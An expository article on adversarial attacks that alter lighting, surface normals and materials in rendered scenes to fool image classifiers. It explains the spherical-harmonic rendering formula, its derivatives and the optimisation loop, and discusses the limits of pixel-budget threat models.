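# Adversarial lighting, surface normals and reflectance found with differentiable renderers

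## Attacking the scene instead of the pixels

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes a digital picture and outputs a label such as "street sign" or "banana", along with a confidence for every label on its list. Most research on making classifiers fail edits the pixels of the picture. A smaller body of work instead changes the lighting, the orientation of surfaces or the material in the scene. Researchers describe a scene in numbers, use a graphics program to turn them into a picture, give the picture to the classifier, and adjust the numbers until the label is wrong.

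Adjusting the scene is much faster with a differentiable renderer, a program that makes an image from a scene and also computes the derivative of each pixel with respect to the scene parameters. For instance, it shows how much each pixel would brighten if the light from the left grew slightly stronger. Combining these pixel changes with the classifier's derivatives gives the change in the classifier's confidence.

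Two papers founded the subject. In *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (2017, published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2019), Zeng, Liu and colleagues placed a renderer in front of trained networks and searched for small changes to surface normals (the directions in which points of a surface face), illumination and material that would alter the output. They tested both object classification and visual question answering, in which a network answers a written question about a picture. In *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (2018, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2019), Liu, Tao and colleagues built an analytic renderer, a differentiable renderer whose derivatives come from closed-form formulas, and used it to search over an object's lighting and shape. They also proposed a new way to limit the size of an attack and used the adversarial images to train classifiers.

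Few papers have studied adversarial lighting so far. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 28 works on differentiable rendering and adversarial attacks. Fifteen altered an object's texture, and only these same two papers altered the illumination.

### Adversarial examples and pixel budgets

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model give a wrong answer. Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term, first used it for images with changes too small to notice. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) prefers a broader definition that also covers larger changes and failed attempts. His example is a photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a state-of-the-art vision model tagged only as "material". Including failed attempts is useful because otherwise every attack would have a success rate of 100% by definition.

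The best-known specimen is a picture of a panda. After the addition of a pattern that a viewer would not notice, a network labelled it "gibbon"; the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the image. It comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who also set the rule that much later work follows. The rule fixes a budget $\epsilon$ and allows every colour value in the picture to move by at most that amount:

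$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $x'$ is the altered one, and the double bars with the infinity sign (the max norm) give the largest change in any single value. The set of all pictures that satisfy the rule is a pixel norm-ball around $x$. Ordinary digital pictures store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. With a budget of 18 levels, a red value of 120 can become anything from 102 to 138, and every other value in the picture can change independently by as much. The panda example used a much smaller budget of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit picture on the scale the network GoogLeNet uses for its inputs.

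Goodfellow and colleagues explain how small changes to many input values can add up to a large change inside a network. Suppose that part of a network multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the products, and that the average size of a weight is $m$. An attacker who moves each value by $\epsilon$, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, shifts the total by $\epsilon m n$. For a picture with 150,000 values and an average weight of 0.01, moving each value by 0.007 shifts the total by 10.5. Their fast gradient sign method applies the same idea to a whole network. It computes the derivative of the network's error with respect to each pixel value and moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the error.

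### How a scene becomes a picture

A photograph is a grid of light measurements, called pixels. Light from a lamp or the sky strikes a surface, and some of it bounces into the camera. The camera's position, direction and field of view determine which point of the scene each pixel shows. That point's brightness in the image depends on the light that reaches it, its material and its surface normal, the unit vector perpendicular to the surface there.

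Computer graphics puts these dependencies into the rendering equation, which James Kajiya published in 1986. Liu and colleagues start from it too. With $\mathbf{l}$ for the direction from which light arrives and $\mathbf{v}$ for the direction in which it leaves, it reads:

$$L_{\text{out}}(p,\mathbf{v}) = L_{\text{glow}}(p,\mathbf{v}) + \int_{S^2} L_{\text{in}}(p,\mathbf{l})\, \beta(p,\mathbf{l},\mathbf{v})\,(\mathbf{n} \cdot \mathbf{l})\, d\mathbf{l}$$

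- $L_{\text{out}}(p,\mathbf{v})$ is the light that leaves the surface point $p$ in the direction $\mathbf{v}$. If that direction leads to the camera, this is the quantity that the pixel records.
- $L_{\text{glow}}(p,\mathbf{v})$ is the light that the point itself gives off. It is zero for anything that does not glow.
- The integral over $S^2$ adds up contributions from all directions of the sphere around the point. For an opaque surface only the half in front of the surface matters.
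- $L_{\text{in}}(p,\mathbf{l})$ is the light arriving at $p$ from the direction $\mathbf{l}$. An attack on the lighting changes this term.
- $\beta(p,\mathbf{l},\mathbf{v})$ is the BRDF (bidirectional reflectance distribution function), which gives how much of the light arriving from one direction leaves in another. It describes the material. For a perfectly matt, or Lambertian, surface it has the same value for all directions, in proportion to the albedo, the fraction of light that the surface reflects.
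- $\mathbf{n} \cdot \mathbf{l}$ is the cosine of the angle between the incoming light and the surface normal $\mathbf{n}$.

Normals matter to a classifier because the brightness of a matt surface depends on the cosine of the angle between its normal and the direction of the light. When a lamp shines straight onto the surface, the cosine is 1. If the surface tilts by 60 degrees, the cosine falls to 0.5 and the surface sends half as much light to the camera, with the same lamp and the same paint. Slightly changing the normals across an object therefore changes its pattern of light and dark.

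The equation also shows how a lighting attack differs from a pixel attack. Repainting one point of a surface changes little beyond the pixels that show it, and Zeng and colleagues observe that a pixel attack amounts to changing the albedo separately for every pixel. Moving a lamp changes a large part of the picture at once. Liu and colleagues describe the light with 147 numbers, 49 per colour channel, which weight a set of smooth functions on the sphere called spherical harmonics. A colour picture of 448 by 448 pixels, the size Zeng and colleagues render, has 602,112 values. Someone who controls only the light therefore has far fewer ways to change the picture, and cannot brighten one pixel without affecting its neighbour on the same smooth surface.

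Solving the equation exactly takes a lot of computation because the light arriving at one point includes light that has bounced off other points. Practical renderers simplify the equation, and the simplifications determine which derivatives they can compute.

### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier completely, including its learned weights, and can compute its derivatives. In a black-box attack, the weights are hidden, but the attacker may be able to submit pictures and see the answers, perhaps only a limited number of times. Goodfellow warns that authors use "black box" inconsistently and asks them to specify how much access they allow. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, still gives white-box and black-box attacks separate sections in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A black-box attacker can also build a substitute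 network, attack that one, and hope the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on a network it wasn't optimised for.

For attacks on a scene, the distinction shows up in the chain rule. Let $U$ be the numbers that describe the light, $I$ the rendered image, and $C$ a cost that falls as the classifier's output moves towards the error the attacker wants. Then

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial U} = \frac{\partial C}{\partial I}\,\frac{\partial I}{\partial U}$$

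The first factor comes from the classifier and is directly available only in the white-box case. The second comes from the renderer, which the attacker runs and can always inspect.

Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label chosen beforehand. In Goodfellow's example, someone trying to get past a face recognition system into a secure building needs a targeted attack, because the system must mistake them for a person who is allowed in. Zeng and colleagues study untargeted attacks. Liu and colleagues use an objective function that covers both goals, with one set of labels whose confidence should fall and an optional set whose confidence should rise.

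### The case against pixel budgets, and for them

Liu and colleagues object that a pixel budget has little to do with how pictures vary in the world. Suppose a pale wall has the value 200, and that values are proportional to the light. If the lamp dims to 70% of its strength, the wall drops to 140. That change of 60 levels is more than three times a budget of 18, although nobody would think it was a different wall. A random speckle of plus or minus 18 levels fits inside the budget, but no ordinary lamp would produce it. Liu and colleagues also show altered images side by side, with the largest pixel change held equal at up to 0.82 of the full range, or about 209 levels. At that size, the images with edited pixels look artificial, while those with altered light or shape still look like pictures of objects. That comparison is a judgement by eye on selected examples.

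They could draw on a broader critique from the same year, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018). Gilmer and colleagues found the same small-change rules in well over fifty papers on defences. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found none. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign, for example, can knock the sign over. They also point out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel, which a person would barely notice, counts as a large change under the usual pixel norms.

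Liu and colleagues also argue that defences work only against the unrealistic attacks they were designed for. Gilmer and colleagues, for example, tested the best defence then known for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It was built to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they altered only the background, with no limit on the size of the changes, the digits stayed readable but the defended network's accuracy fell to zero.

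The pixel budget is still useful, as Liu and colleagues grant. It makes a simple, well-posed research problem that requires no knowledge of how images form and allows any change within the limit. Goodfellow says the underlying reason for the budget is labelling. Scoring a classifier on altered pictures requires the correct answer for each one, and human labelling is slow. If the budget is small enough that a panda still looks like a panda, the altered picture keeps the original's label and a computer can do the scoring. On this account, the budget should be as large as it can be without changing the correct labels, and the changes need not be invisible. Goodfellow calls the exercise a toy game for basic research and does not offer it as a model of real threats.

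Defences have proved hard to evaluate even against attacks that only make small changes to pixels. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later tests showed to be weaker than first reported. Rendered scenes add another difficulty, because a wrong label may come from a flaw in the renderer or from the lighting. A fixed limit on pixel changes is therefore still the cleaner way to compare two networks under identical conditions, but it is a poor guide to how a change of lighting will affect them.

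### Limits on the scene itself

In place of the pixel norm-ball, Liu and colleagues propose the parametric norm-ball, the same kind of limit placed on physical scene parameters:

$$\|U' - U\|_\infty \le \delta$$

where $U$ holds the original lighting numbers, $U'$ the altered ones, and $\delta$ is the largest change allowed in any of them. In one of their comparisons $\delta$ is 0.1 for each lighting coefficient. For shape, they let each surface point move by at most 0.002 along each axis. Pixels may then change by whatever amount the new light or shape produces.

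The drawback is that physical parameters have no common unit. Zeng and colleagues note that colour values run from 0 to 255 while an object's position has no bounds, so no obvious threshold works for both. They search over physical parameters but keep the limit on the image. With their differentiable renderer, they cut back any pixel change of more than 18 levels after each step. They therefore count an attack as small if the picture has hardly changed, whereas Liu and colleagues count it as small if the lighting numbers stay close to where they began, even though the picture may look quite different. This difference alone means that the two papers' success rates are not directly comparable.

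A parametric limit also does not guarantee realism. It keeps the altered light near the original, but the 147 numbers can still combine into a light that no room or sky produces.

### A hand on the lamps, or ordinary daylight

Adversarial lighting is lighting chosen by optimisation to make a model err on the scene being lit. The founding papers present research on it in two ways. Zeng and colleagues describe their attacks as both a security concern and a tool for diagnosing vision systems. Liu and colleagues discuss real-world attacks and also say that classifiers should withstand changes that occur naturally.

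On the security reading, somebody controls the lamps. The question is whether the lights within that person's reach include at least one that makes the classifier fail. Writing $B$ for that set of lights, $r$ for the renderer, $f$ for the classifier and $y$ for the correct label, the attacker needs

$$f(r(U)) \ne y \quad \text{for some } U \in B$$

An attacker needs only one such light, however rare it would be in nature, but has to produce it with real equipment. The objection about the stop sign applies here too, because a person with access to the lamps could switch them off or dazzle the camera. A carefully optimised light makes sense mainly when the scene must still look ordinary to people present, a situation that Gilmer and colleagues classify under non-suspicious inputs.

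The other reading is a stress test for light that occurs anyway: low sun, a street lamp, a cloudy afternoon. Nobody means any harm, so the failures are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, and the optimiser serves only as a way of finding weak spots. What matters here is a probability,

$$P_{U \sim D}\big[f(r(U)) \ne y\big]$$

where $D$ is the distribution of lights at the place where the classifier will work. The two quantities can lie far apart. If one light in a million within $B$ causes an error, a good optimiser may find it every time and report a success rate of 100%, while a camera on a street corner might run for years without meeting it. Conversely, a classifier that fails every evening at dusk has a serious problem that takes no optimiser to find. Estimating the probability requires a sample of lights from $D$, rendered or photographed, and a count of the errors.

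## An image formula whose lighting derivatives can be written down

Liu and colleagues make the rendering equation quick to differentiate by simplifying its integral to a sum of 49 terms per colour channel. Each derivative of that sum fits on one line.

### What the simplifications remove from the picture

Liu and colleagues drop the term for glowing surfaces, treat the air as empty and let no light pass into an object. The pictures therefore contain no fog, and materials such as milk and skin look like plastic. Five further assumptions simplify the formula most. One is about triangles, because the 3D models are meshes of small flat triangles.

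| Assumption | Effect on the equation | What disappears from the picture |
|---|---|---|
| One bounce | Light goes from its source to the surface and straight to the camera | Light thrown onto the object by a nearby wall, or by another part of the same object |
| No cast shadows | Nothing blocks the light on its way to the surface | The shadow of a nose on a cheek, or of a tree on a road |
| Matt surface | The BRDF becomes a single number, $\rho$ | Highlights, reflections, the sheen of brushed metal |
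| Distant light | The arriving light depends on direction only | The bright patch close to a desk lamp |
| One colour per triangle | $\rho$ is constant across each triangle | Painted detail finer than a triangle |

Losing cast shadows matters most for research on lighting. Ramamoorthi's book chapter *Modeling Illumination Variation with Spherical Harmonics*, which derives the same image formula, distinguishes them from attached shadows. An attached shadow, such as the dark side of a ball, occurs where the surface faces away from the lamp. A cast shadow occurs where the surface faces the lamp but something blocks the light. The simplified equation keeps only attached shadows. When a real lamp moves, the edges of cast shadows move across the scene, and an optimiser using this renderer can't find the errors those edges might cause.

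The assumption that light is distant is less restrictive. Ramamoorthi considers it reasonable outdoors and fairly accurate in many rooms, where the lamps are far away relative to the object's size. It excludes slide projectors, which can put a different brightness on every point of a surface.

With these assumptions, the value of a pixel that shows a point with normal $\mathbf{n}$ is

$$I = \rho \int_{S^2} L_{\text{in}}(\mathbf{l})\, \max(\mathbf{n}\cdot\mathbf{l},\, 0)\, d\mathbf{l}$$

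The light no longer depends on the position $p$, and the formula no longer depends on the viewing direction $\mathbf{v}$. The clamped cosine, $\max(\mathbf{n}\cdot\mathbf{l}, 0)$, equals the cosine for light from in front of the surface and zero for light from behind, which produces the attached shadows.

Two points with the same normal and the same $\rho$ now have the same brightness, wherever they are on the object. For example, every point on the face of a flat road sign has the same normal, so a change of light multiplies all its red values by one factor, all its green values by another and all its blue values by a third. The light can only tint, brighten or dim the face of the sign, however elaborate the lighting is. It can create a pattern that isn't already in the paint only if the surface is curved or angular.

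### Describing the light with 49 numbers

The light $L_{\text{in}}$ can still be any function of direction. Describing it exactly would take infinitely many numbers, so Liu and colleagues approximate it with spherical harmonics. A sum of spherical harmonics can describe any function of direction, just as a sum of sine waves, from low pitch to high, can describe a sound. The harmonics come in bands, numbered from 0. Band $b$ contains $2b+1$ functions $Y_{b,m}$, with $m$ running from $-b$ to $b$, and higher bands vary more rapidly across the sphere.

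The functions with $m=0$ depend only on $z$, the height of a direction, which is 1 straight up, 0 at the horizon and −1 straight down. In the first three bands they are

$$Y_{0,0} \approx 0.282, \qquad Y_{1,0} \approx 0.489\,z, \qquad Y_{2,0} \approx 0.315\,(3z^2-1)$$

Adding some of $Y_{0,0}$ to a light brightens it equally from all directions. Adding some of $Y_{1,0}$ brightens it from above and dims it by the same amount from below. Adding some of $Y_{2,0}$ brightens it from above and below and dims it around the horizon.

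The whole light is a weighted sum of such functions:

$$L_{\text{in}}(\mathbf{l}) \approx \sum_{b=0}^{6}\sum_{m=-b}^{b} U_{b,m}\,Y_{b,m}(\mathbf{l}), \qquad U_{b,m} = \int_{S^2} L_{\text{in}}(\mathbf{l})\,Y_{b,m}(\mathbf{l})\,d\mathbf{l}$$

An attack changes the weights $U_{b,m}$, which are the lighting coefficients. The integral on the right gives each coefficient separately because spherical harmonics are orthonormal, meaning that the product of two different ones integrates to zero over the sphere and the square of each integrates to one. For a uniform light of strength 1, the integral gives $U_{0,0} \approx 3.545$ and zero for all other coefficients.

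One can record real lighting by photographing a mirrored ball, which reflects the surroundings from nearly every direction, and computing the integrals from the picture. Liu and colleagues take their starting light from Ramamoorthi and Hanrahan's *An Efficient Representation for Irradiance Environment Maps* (2001), whose examples include recordings of Grace Cathedral and a eucalyptus grove. Stopping at band 6 leaves $1+3+5+7+9+11+13 = 49$ coefficients for each of red, green and blue, or 147 in total.

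Cutting off the higher bands blurs the light, so a small, intense source such as the sun becomes a broad glow. *Fitting Spherical Gaussians to Dynamic HDRI Sequences* (2024) describes spherical harmonics as compact and efficient but limited to low-frequency lighting, which varies slowly with direction. Other families of functions, including spherical Gaussians, can represent both sharp and soft lights with relatively few parameters.

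### How a matt surface averages the light

The clamped cosine is also a function of direction, so it has its own expansion in spherical harmonics. The expansion is simplest for a surface that faces straight up, because its clamped cosine is the same in every compass direction and so only the functions with $m=0$ can appear. Liu and colleagues take the coefficients of these functions, $G_b$, from Ronen Basri and David Jacobs's *Lambertian Reflectance and Linear Subspaces* (2003). For bands 0 to 6 they are about 0.886, 1.023, 0.495, 0, −0.111, 0 and 0.050.

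For a surface that faces another way, the same function turns with the normal. Turning a spherical harmonic gives a mixture of harmonics from the same band and never brings in another band. The coefficients for a general normal are therefore

$$G_{b,m}(\mathbf{n}) = \sqrt{\frac{4\pi}{2b+1}}\;G_b\;Y_{b,m}(\mathbf{n})$$

All that remains is to multiply the expansion of the light by that of the clamped cosine and integrate. The product of two sums with 49 terms each has 2,401 terms. By orthonormality all of them integrate to zero except the 49 in which a harmonic meets itself, and the pixel becomes

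$$I = \rho \sum_{b=0}^{6} A_b \sum_{m=-b}^{b} U_{b,m}\,Y_{b,m}(\mathbf{n}), \qquad A_b = \sqrt{\frac{4\pi}{2b+1}}\;G_b$$

The factors $A_b$ indicate how strongly a matt surface responds to each band of the light. For bands 0 to 6, Ramamoorthi lists them as $\pi$, $2\pi/3$, $\pi/4$, 0, $-\pi/24$, 0 and $\pi/64$. Once the light is cut off after band 6, using only these seven factors adds no further error, because the light has no higher bands for the rest of the clamped cosine to multiply.

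Ramamoorthi compares the surface to a low-pass filter, which lets slow variation through and suppresses fast variation. The shading on a plaster bust, for example, stays smooth even in a room with several lamps and windows, because each point averages the light from the hemisphere in front of it.

### The derivatives, and why the light is the easy variable

Each lighting coefficient appears once in the formula, multiplied by quantities that do not depend on the light. Its derivative is whatever multiplies it:

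$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial U_{b,m}} = \rho\,A_b\,Y_{b,m}(\mathbf{n})$$

Differentiating with respect to $\rho$ leaves the rest of the sum:

$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial \rho} = \sum_{b=0}^{6} A_b \sum_{m=-b}^{b} U_{b,m}\,Y_{b,m}(\mathbf{n})$$

This second derivative is the irradiance, the total light falling on the surface weighted by the clamped cosine. Repainting a triangle therefore has the largest effect where the irradiance is highest. Changing the light has no effect on a perfectly black surface, where $\rho = 0$.

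The picture is linear in the lighting coefficients. Collect the derivatives in a table $J$ with one row for each colour value in the picture and one column for each coefficient. Then for any change of light $\Delta U$, large or small,

$$I(U + \Delta U) = I(U) + J\,\Delta U$$

The derivatives in $J$ give the exact effect of a lighting change of any size, as long as the object and the camera stay still, whereas derivatives normally predict only the effect of small changes. $J$ does not depend on the current light, so a program can compute it once for each view and reuse it. Each column of $J$ is an image of the object lit by one spherical harmonic alone, with negative values where that harmonic subtracts light.

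Real scenes are linear in the light too. Ramamoorthi points out that a picture taken under several lamps is the sum of the pictures taken under each lamp separately. This holds even with highlights, cast shadows and light bouncing between surfaces. With a fixed camera, one could photograph an object under each lamp in turn, then add the photographs to compute its appearance under any mixture of those lamps. The linearity therefore doesn't depend on the simplifications of Liu and colleagues, which reduce the number of columns to 49 per channel and supply a formula for each, so that nobody has to measure or simulate them. In practice, the camera breaks the linearity because it clips very bright values and usually stores brightness on a nonlinear scale.

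The classifier is not linear, however, so the effect of a lighting change on its output depends on the current image. An optimiser therefore has to recompute the classifier's derivatives after each step.

The formula allows the light to become negative. In uniform light of strength 1, raising $U_{1,0}$ above about 2.05 makes the light from straight below negative, which no lamp can produce. According to Ramamoorthi, Belhumeur and Kriegman showed that the pictures of an object under all physically possible lights form a convex cone, so adding two such pictures or brightening one gives another possible picture. The update rule that Liu and colleagues use has no term that keeps the light non-negative, so optimised coefficients need a separate check before anyone tries to build the light.

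### A worked example: one pixel facing up

If a surface faces straight up, along the $z$ axis, every harmonic with $m \neq 0$ is zero in that direction, so only seven of the 49 coefficients could affect its pixel. For those seven, $Y_{b,0}(\mathbf{n}) = \sqrt{(2b+1)/4\pi}$, which cancels the square root in $A_b$ and leaves $\partial I/\partial U_{b,0} = \rho\,G_b$. With $\rho = 0.5$, raising one of these coefficients by 0.1, the limit that Liu and colleagues set in one of their comparisons, changes the pixel by $0.05\,G_b$.

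The table gives the result for each band. The last column gives each band's share of the clamped cosine's energy, which is the integral of the squared clamped cosine.

| Band | Coefficients in the band | Response $A_b$ | Pixel change when $U_{b,0}$ rises by 0.1 | Share of the clamped cosine's energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.142 | +0.044 | 37.5% |
| 1 | 3 | 2.094 | +0.051 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.785 | +0.025 | 11.7% |
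| 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | −0.131 | −0.006 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 13 | 0.049 | +0.002 | 0.1% |

Because the formula is linear, the changes add up. An attacker who raises the coefficients of bands 0, 1, 2 and 6 by 0.1 and lowers that of band 4 by 0.1 brightens the pixel by about 0.128, the most this limit allows here. If full brightness is 1, that is about 33 of the 255 levels of an ordinary digital picture. Matching the effect of band 1 with band 4 alone would require changing band 4's coefficient about nine times as much.

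Anyone who reproduces these figures should check how the program defines albedo. Liu and colleagues call $\rho$ the albedo but use it in place of the BRDF in the rendering equation. Strictly, as Ramamoorthi explains, the albedo of a matt surface is $\pi$ times its BRDF. The formula therefore gives a surface with an albedo of 0.5 a brightness of 1.57 in a uniform light of strength 1, instead of 0.5. The difference only rescales the light and doesn't change which pictures the renderer can make, but it affects comparisons of attack budgets. A limit of 0.1 in this convention corresponds to about 0.31 in a program that divides the albedo by $\pi$.

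### Which coefficients matter

Bands 3 and 5 together hold 18 coefficients per colour channel, and none of them has any effect on a matt surface. The zeros in the table are exact and hold for every normal. Write $x$ for the cosine of the angle between the light and the normal. Then

$$\max(x, 0) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,x + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|x|$$

The first part, $x$, belongs entirely to band 1. The second part, $|x|$, has the same value in opposite directions, while harmonics in odd bands change sign, so they cannot contribute to it. The clamped cosine therefore contains only band 1 and the even bands.

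An attacker gains nothing by changing 54 of the 147 numbers when the object is matt. The picture's derivatives with respect to them are always zero, so an optimiser that follows derivatives never changes them. Random changes to the light do alter them, but the picture stays the same. Two lights that differ only in bands 3 and 5 therefore give identical pictures of a matt object, and no one can tell from the pictures which light was used.

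The 22 coefficients in bands 4 and 6 have only a small effect. Ramamoorthi and Hanrahan showed that the nine in bands 0 to 2 are enough to compute the irradiance with an average error of 1%. They rendered one sphere from a detailed precomputed map of the irradiance and another from the nine coefficients, and found no perceptible difference. With nine coefficients, the brightness of a matt surface is a quadratic polynomial in the three components of its normal.

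Basri and Jacobs reached the same result independently. According to Ramamoorthi, they found that bands 0 to 2 capture over 99.2% of the clamped cosine's energy, and bands 0 and 1 alone capture 87.5%. The shares in the table add up to the same totals. Basri and Jacobs also showed that the nine-coefficient version has an average accuracy of at least 98% under any non-negative lighting.

These are averages, and individual pixels can be further off. Liu and colleagues quote the 1% as a "pixel intensity error" without saying that it is an average. Light from a single distant lamp is harder to approximate than light from most real surroundings. A surface exactly edge-on to the lamp should be black, but nine coefficients give it about 9% of the brightness of a surface that faces the lamp. With all 49 coefficients, the error there is still about 4%. Such errors look smaller in the energy figure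 because energy depends on the square of brightness. The missing 0.8% of the energy corresponds to a typical error of about 9% of the typical brightness across all directions.

Ramamoorthi describes experiments on photographs of faces, basketballs and other mostly matt objects, each seen from one viewpoint under many lights. Five basis pictures were enough to reproduce nearly all of the variation. Five are enough, instead of nine, because a single photograph shows only surfaces that face the camera. For one face, three pictures accounted for 90% of the variance and five for 94%, compared with 91% and 97% in theory. Ramamoorthi attributes the gap mainly to highlights, cast shadows and imperfect measurements.

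By this count, adversarial lighting of a matt object from a fixed viewpoint has 147 coefficients but only about 15 effective controls, five for each colour channel. The count is rough because variance measures how much the pixels change, not how a classifier reacts to them. A classifier could respond strongly to a faint pattern from band 4.

Liu and colleagues argue that spherical harmonics keep the optimised light realistic because slow variation dominates natural lighting. They support this with the 1% figure, but Ramamoorthi and Hanrahan's result is about matt surfaces, which barely respond to fast variation in the light. It does not show that natural light lacks fast variation, and direct sunlight is a counterexample. The result justifies using a blurred light on a matt object, because a sharper one would give almost the same picture. The formula cannot produce the small bright highlight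 that the sun leaves on a glossy car or the sharp shadow that a lamp post casts in sunlight.

### Speed and memory compared with OpenDR

The main alternative in 2018 was to let software work out the derivatives. *OpenDR* (Loper and Black, 2014), a renderer, does this with automatic differentiation, in which a program breaks a calculation into elementary operations and applies the chain rule to each. Loper and Black demonstrated it by estimating the shape of people's bodies from a Kinect camera's colour and depth images. With this method, a user can change the image formula without working out new derivatives by hand, but the program can need a lot of memory because it has to keep track of intermediate results.

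Liu and colleagues report that their renderer is orders of magnitude faster than OpenDR. It handled problems with more than 100,000 variables, while OpenDR ran out of memory above about 3,500. The formula makes it fast because each derivative with respect to the light is a product of three numbers, none of which changes during the search if the object and camera are fixed. In their tests, the running time depended on how many pixels needed derivatives.

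The memory advantage matters little for lighting, because 147 coefficients fit easily within OpenDR's limit of 3,500. It matters for changes of shape, because Liu and colleagues refine their meshes to more than 10,000 corner points, which at three coordinates each makes over 30,000 variables. Lighting is also simpler because changing it never alters which point a pixel shows. When an object changes shape, its outline can move across a pixel and make the pixel's colour jump. Without cast shadows, there are no shadow edges to cause jumps under changing light either.

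The comparison is of little use for judging current software. Since OpenDR appeared, differentiable rendering has become popular, with many different methods, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' project page.

### Whether classifiers recognise the rendered objects

A simplified renderer is useful for testing a classifier only if the classifier can recognise the unaltered pictures. Liu and colleagues checked this with ResNet-101, a widely used classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They considered large public collections of 3D models, such as ShapeNet, too coarse for realistic pictures, so they gathered 75 detailed models with painted surfaces from two commercial websites. They rendered the models from 16 directions around the object at a fixed height, at two sizes, against plain colours or real photographs. They plotted the network's confidence in the correct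 label for 10,000 pictures and concluded that the rendering was faithful enough for networks trained on photographs.

Liu and colleagues kept only the combinations of model, view, size and background that the network had already classified correctly, and they don't report how many they discarded. The 10,000 pictures therefore show that the renderer can produce many images that the network recognises with confidence, but not how often it does. With 16 directions and two sizes, 75 models give 2,400 pictures for each choice of background, so the researchers could always collect more successes by trying more backgrounds.

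Selecting pictures that the network classifies correctly is the right way to begin an attack, because an attack on a picture it already gets wrong would prove nothing. But the network's success on those pictures is weak evidence of realism, since it may recognise a banana by its outline and colour even if the shading looks like plastic. A better test would be to photograph real objects under measured lights, render the same objects under the same lights, and compare the network's accuracy on both sets without discarding any pictures.

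## Searching for a light that changes the answer

Liu and colleagues start with a rendered picture that ResNet-101 labels correctly, using lighting recorded at a real place. They avoid cases where the network could answer with a near-synonym of the correct label, since that would hardly be an error. They then repeat a short calculation several times, changing the 147 lighting coefficients until the network labels the picture incorrectly.

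### One round of the search

For the cost that the search tries to lower, Liu and colleagues use

$$C = -\text{CrossEntropy}(f(I), c) + \text{CrossEntropy}(f(I), t)$$

Here $f(I)$ is the classifier's output for the image $I$, $c$ is the correct label and $t$ is a wrong label of the attacker's choice. The cross-entropy for a label is minus the natural logarithm of the classifier's confidence in it. Writing $P_c$ and $P_t$ for the two confidences gives

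$$C = \ln P_c - \ln P_t$$

An attacker who will accept any wrong label leaves out the second term and minimizes only $\ln P_c$, which falls as the confidence in the correct label falls.

One round goes as follows:

1. Render the object under the current coefficients $U$ and classify the picture.
2. Stop if the label is wrong or if the permitted number of rounds has run out.
3. Work backwards through the classifier to find $\partial C/\partial I$, the derivative of the cost with respect to every colour value in the picture.
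4. Multiply by the renderer's derivatives, $\partial I/\partial U$, to find how the cost depends on each of the 147 coefficients.
5. Move the coefficients a small step in the direction that lowers the cost, with $\gamma$ for the step size:

$$U \leftarrow U - \gamma\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial I}\,\frac{\partial I}{\partial U}$$

Liu and colleagues set the step to 0.05 and allowed at most 30 rounds when searching for the adversarial lights they later used in training. They report that a search normally takes a few seconds and needs fewer than ten rounds. They give an average of 12 minutes for Zeng and colleagues' method, but the two groups used different renderers and attacked different networks.

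The multiplication in step 4 shows why light is a blunter tool than pixels. For one colour channel, with $k$ counting the pixels, it comes to

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial U_{b,m}} = A_b \sum_k \frac{\partial C}{\partial I_k}\,\rho_k\,Y_{b,m}(\mathbf{n}_k)$$

The sum compares the classifier's derivatives, pixel by pixel, with an image of the object lit by a single harmonic. It is large only if the two match over broad areas. Where neighbouring pixels on a smooth surface have derivatives of opposite sign, their contributions nearly cancel, whereas a pixel attack can exploit both derivatives.

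In one published example, ResNet-101 recognised a T-shirt with 86% confidence under the original light. Under the optimised light, its top label was "miniskirt" at 28%, followed by "T-shirt" at 21%. In another example, the network labelled a street sign "water tower" at 48%, followed by "street sign" at 18%. Researchers often score ImageNet classifiers by whether the correct label is among the top five, and neither picture would count as an error by that measure.

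A margin as narrow as 28 to 21 is expected when the search stops at the first wrong label. The narrow margin makes the result fragile, because a small mismatch between the computed light and a real lamp could restore the correct answer. An attacker who wants to build the light would do better to continue the search until the margin is wide.

An attack that chooses the wrong label in advance must also check that no other label scores higher. A classifier computes a raw score $z$ for every label, then turns the scores into confidences by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. The total cancels out of the cost, which becomes $z_c - z_t$, the correct label's score minus the chosen label's. A negative cost therefore guarantees only that the chosen label outranks the correct one, and some other label may outrank both. Liu and colleagues demonstrate this kind of attack with shape instead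 of light. They moved the surface points of a model jaguar until the network labelled it a cat from one direction and a dog from another, with confidences of 90% and 93% according to their conference poster.

Zeng and colleagues run a similar loop. Their loss function is $P_c$ itself, without the logarithm. They keep only the sign of each derivative, as in the fast gradient sign method, and allow up to 120 rounds.

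### One light for several cameras

A light optimised for one view may stop working when the camera moves. Liu and colleagues therefore also search for a single light that causes errors from several directions. They add up the costs of all the views, so the derivatives add up too:

$$U \leftarrow U - \gamma \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{cameras}} \frac{\partial C}{\partial I_i}\,\frac{\partial I_i}{\partial U}$$

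Only the camera moves between views, while the object and the light stay fixed. A matt surface looks equally bright from every direction, so a change in the light brightens or darkens a patch by the same amount in every view where it appears. This means the views can't be changed independently. But several cameras show surfaces facing many more directions than one camera can, so more of the 147 coefficients noticeably affect at least one picture.

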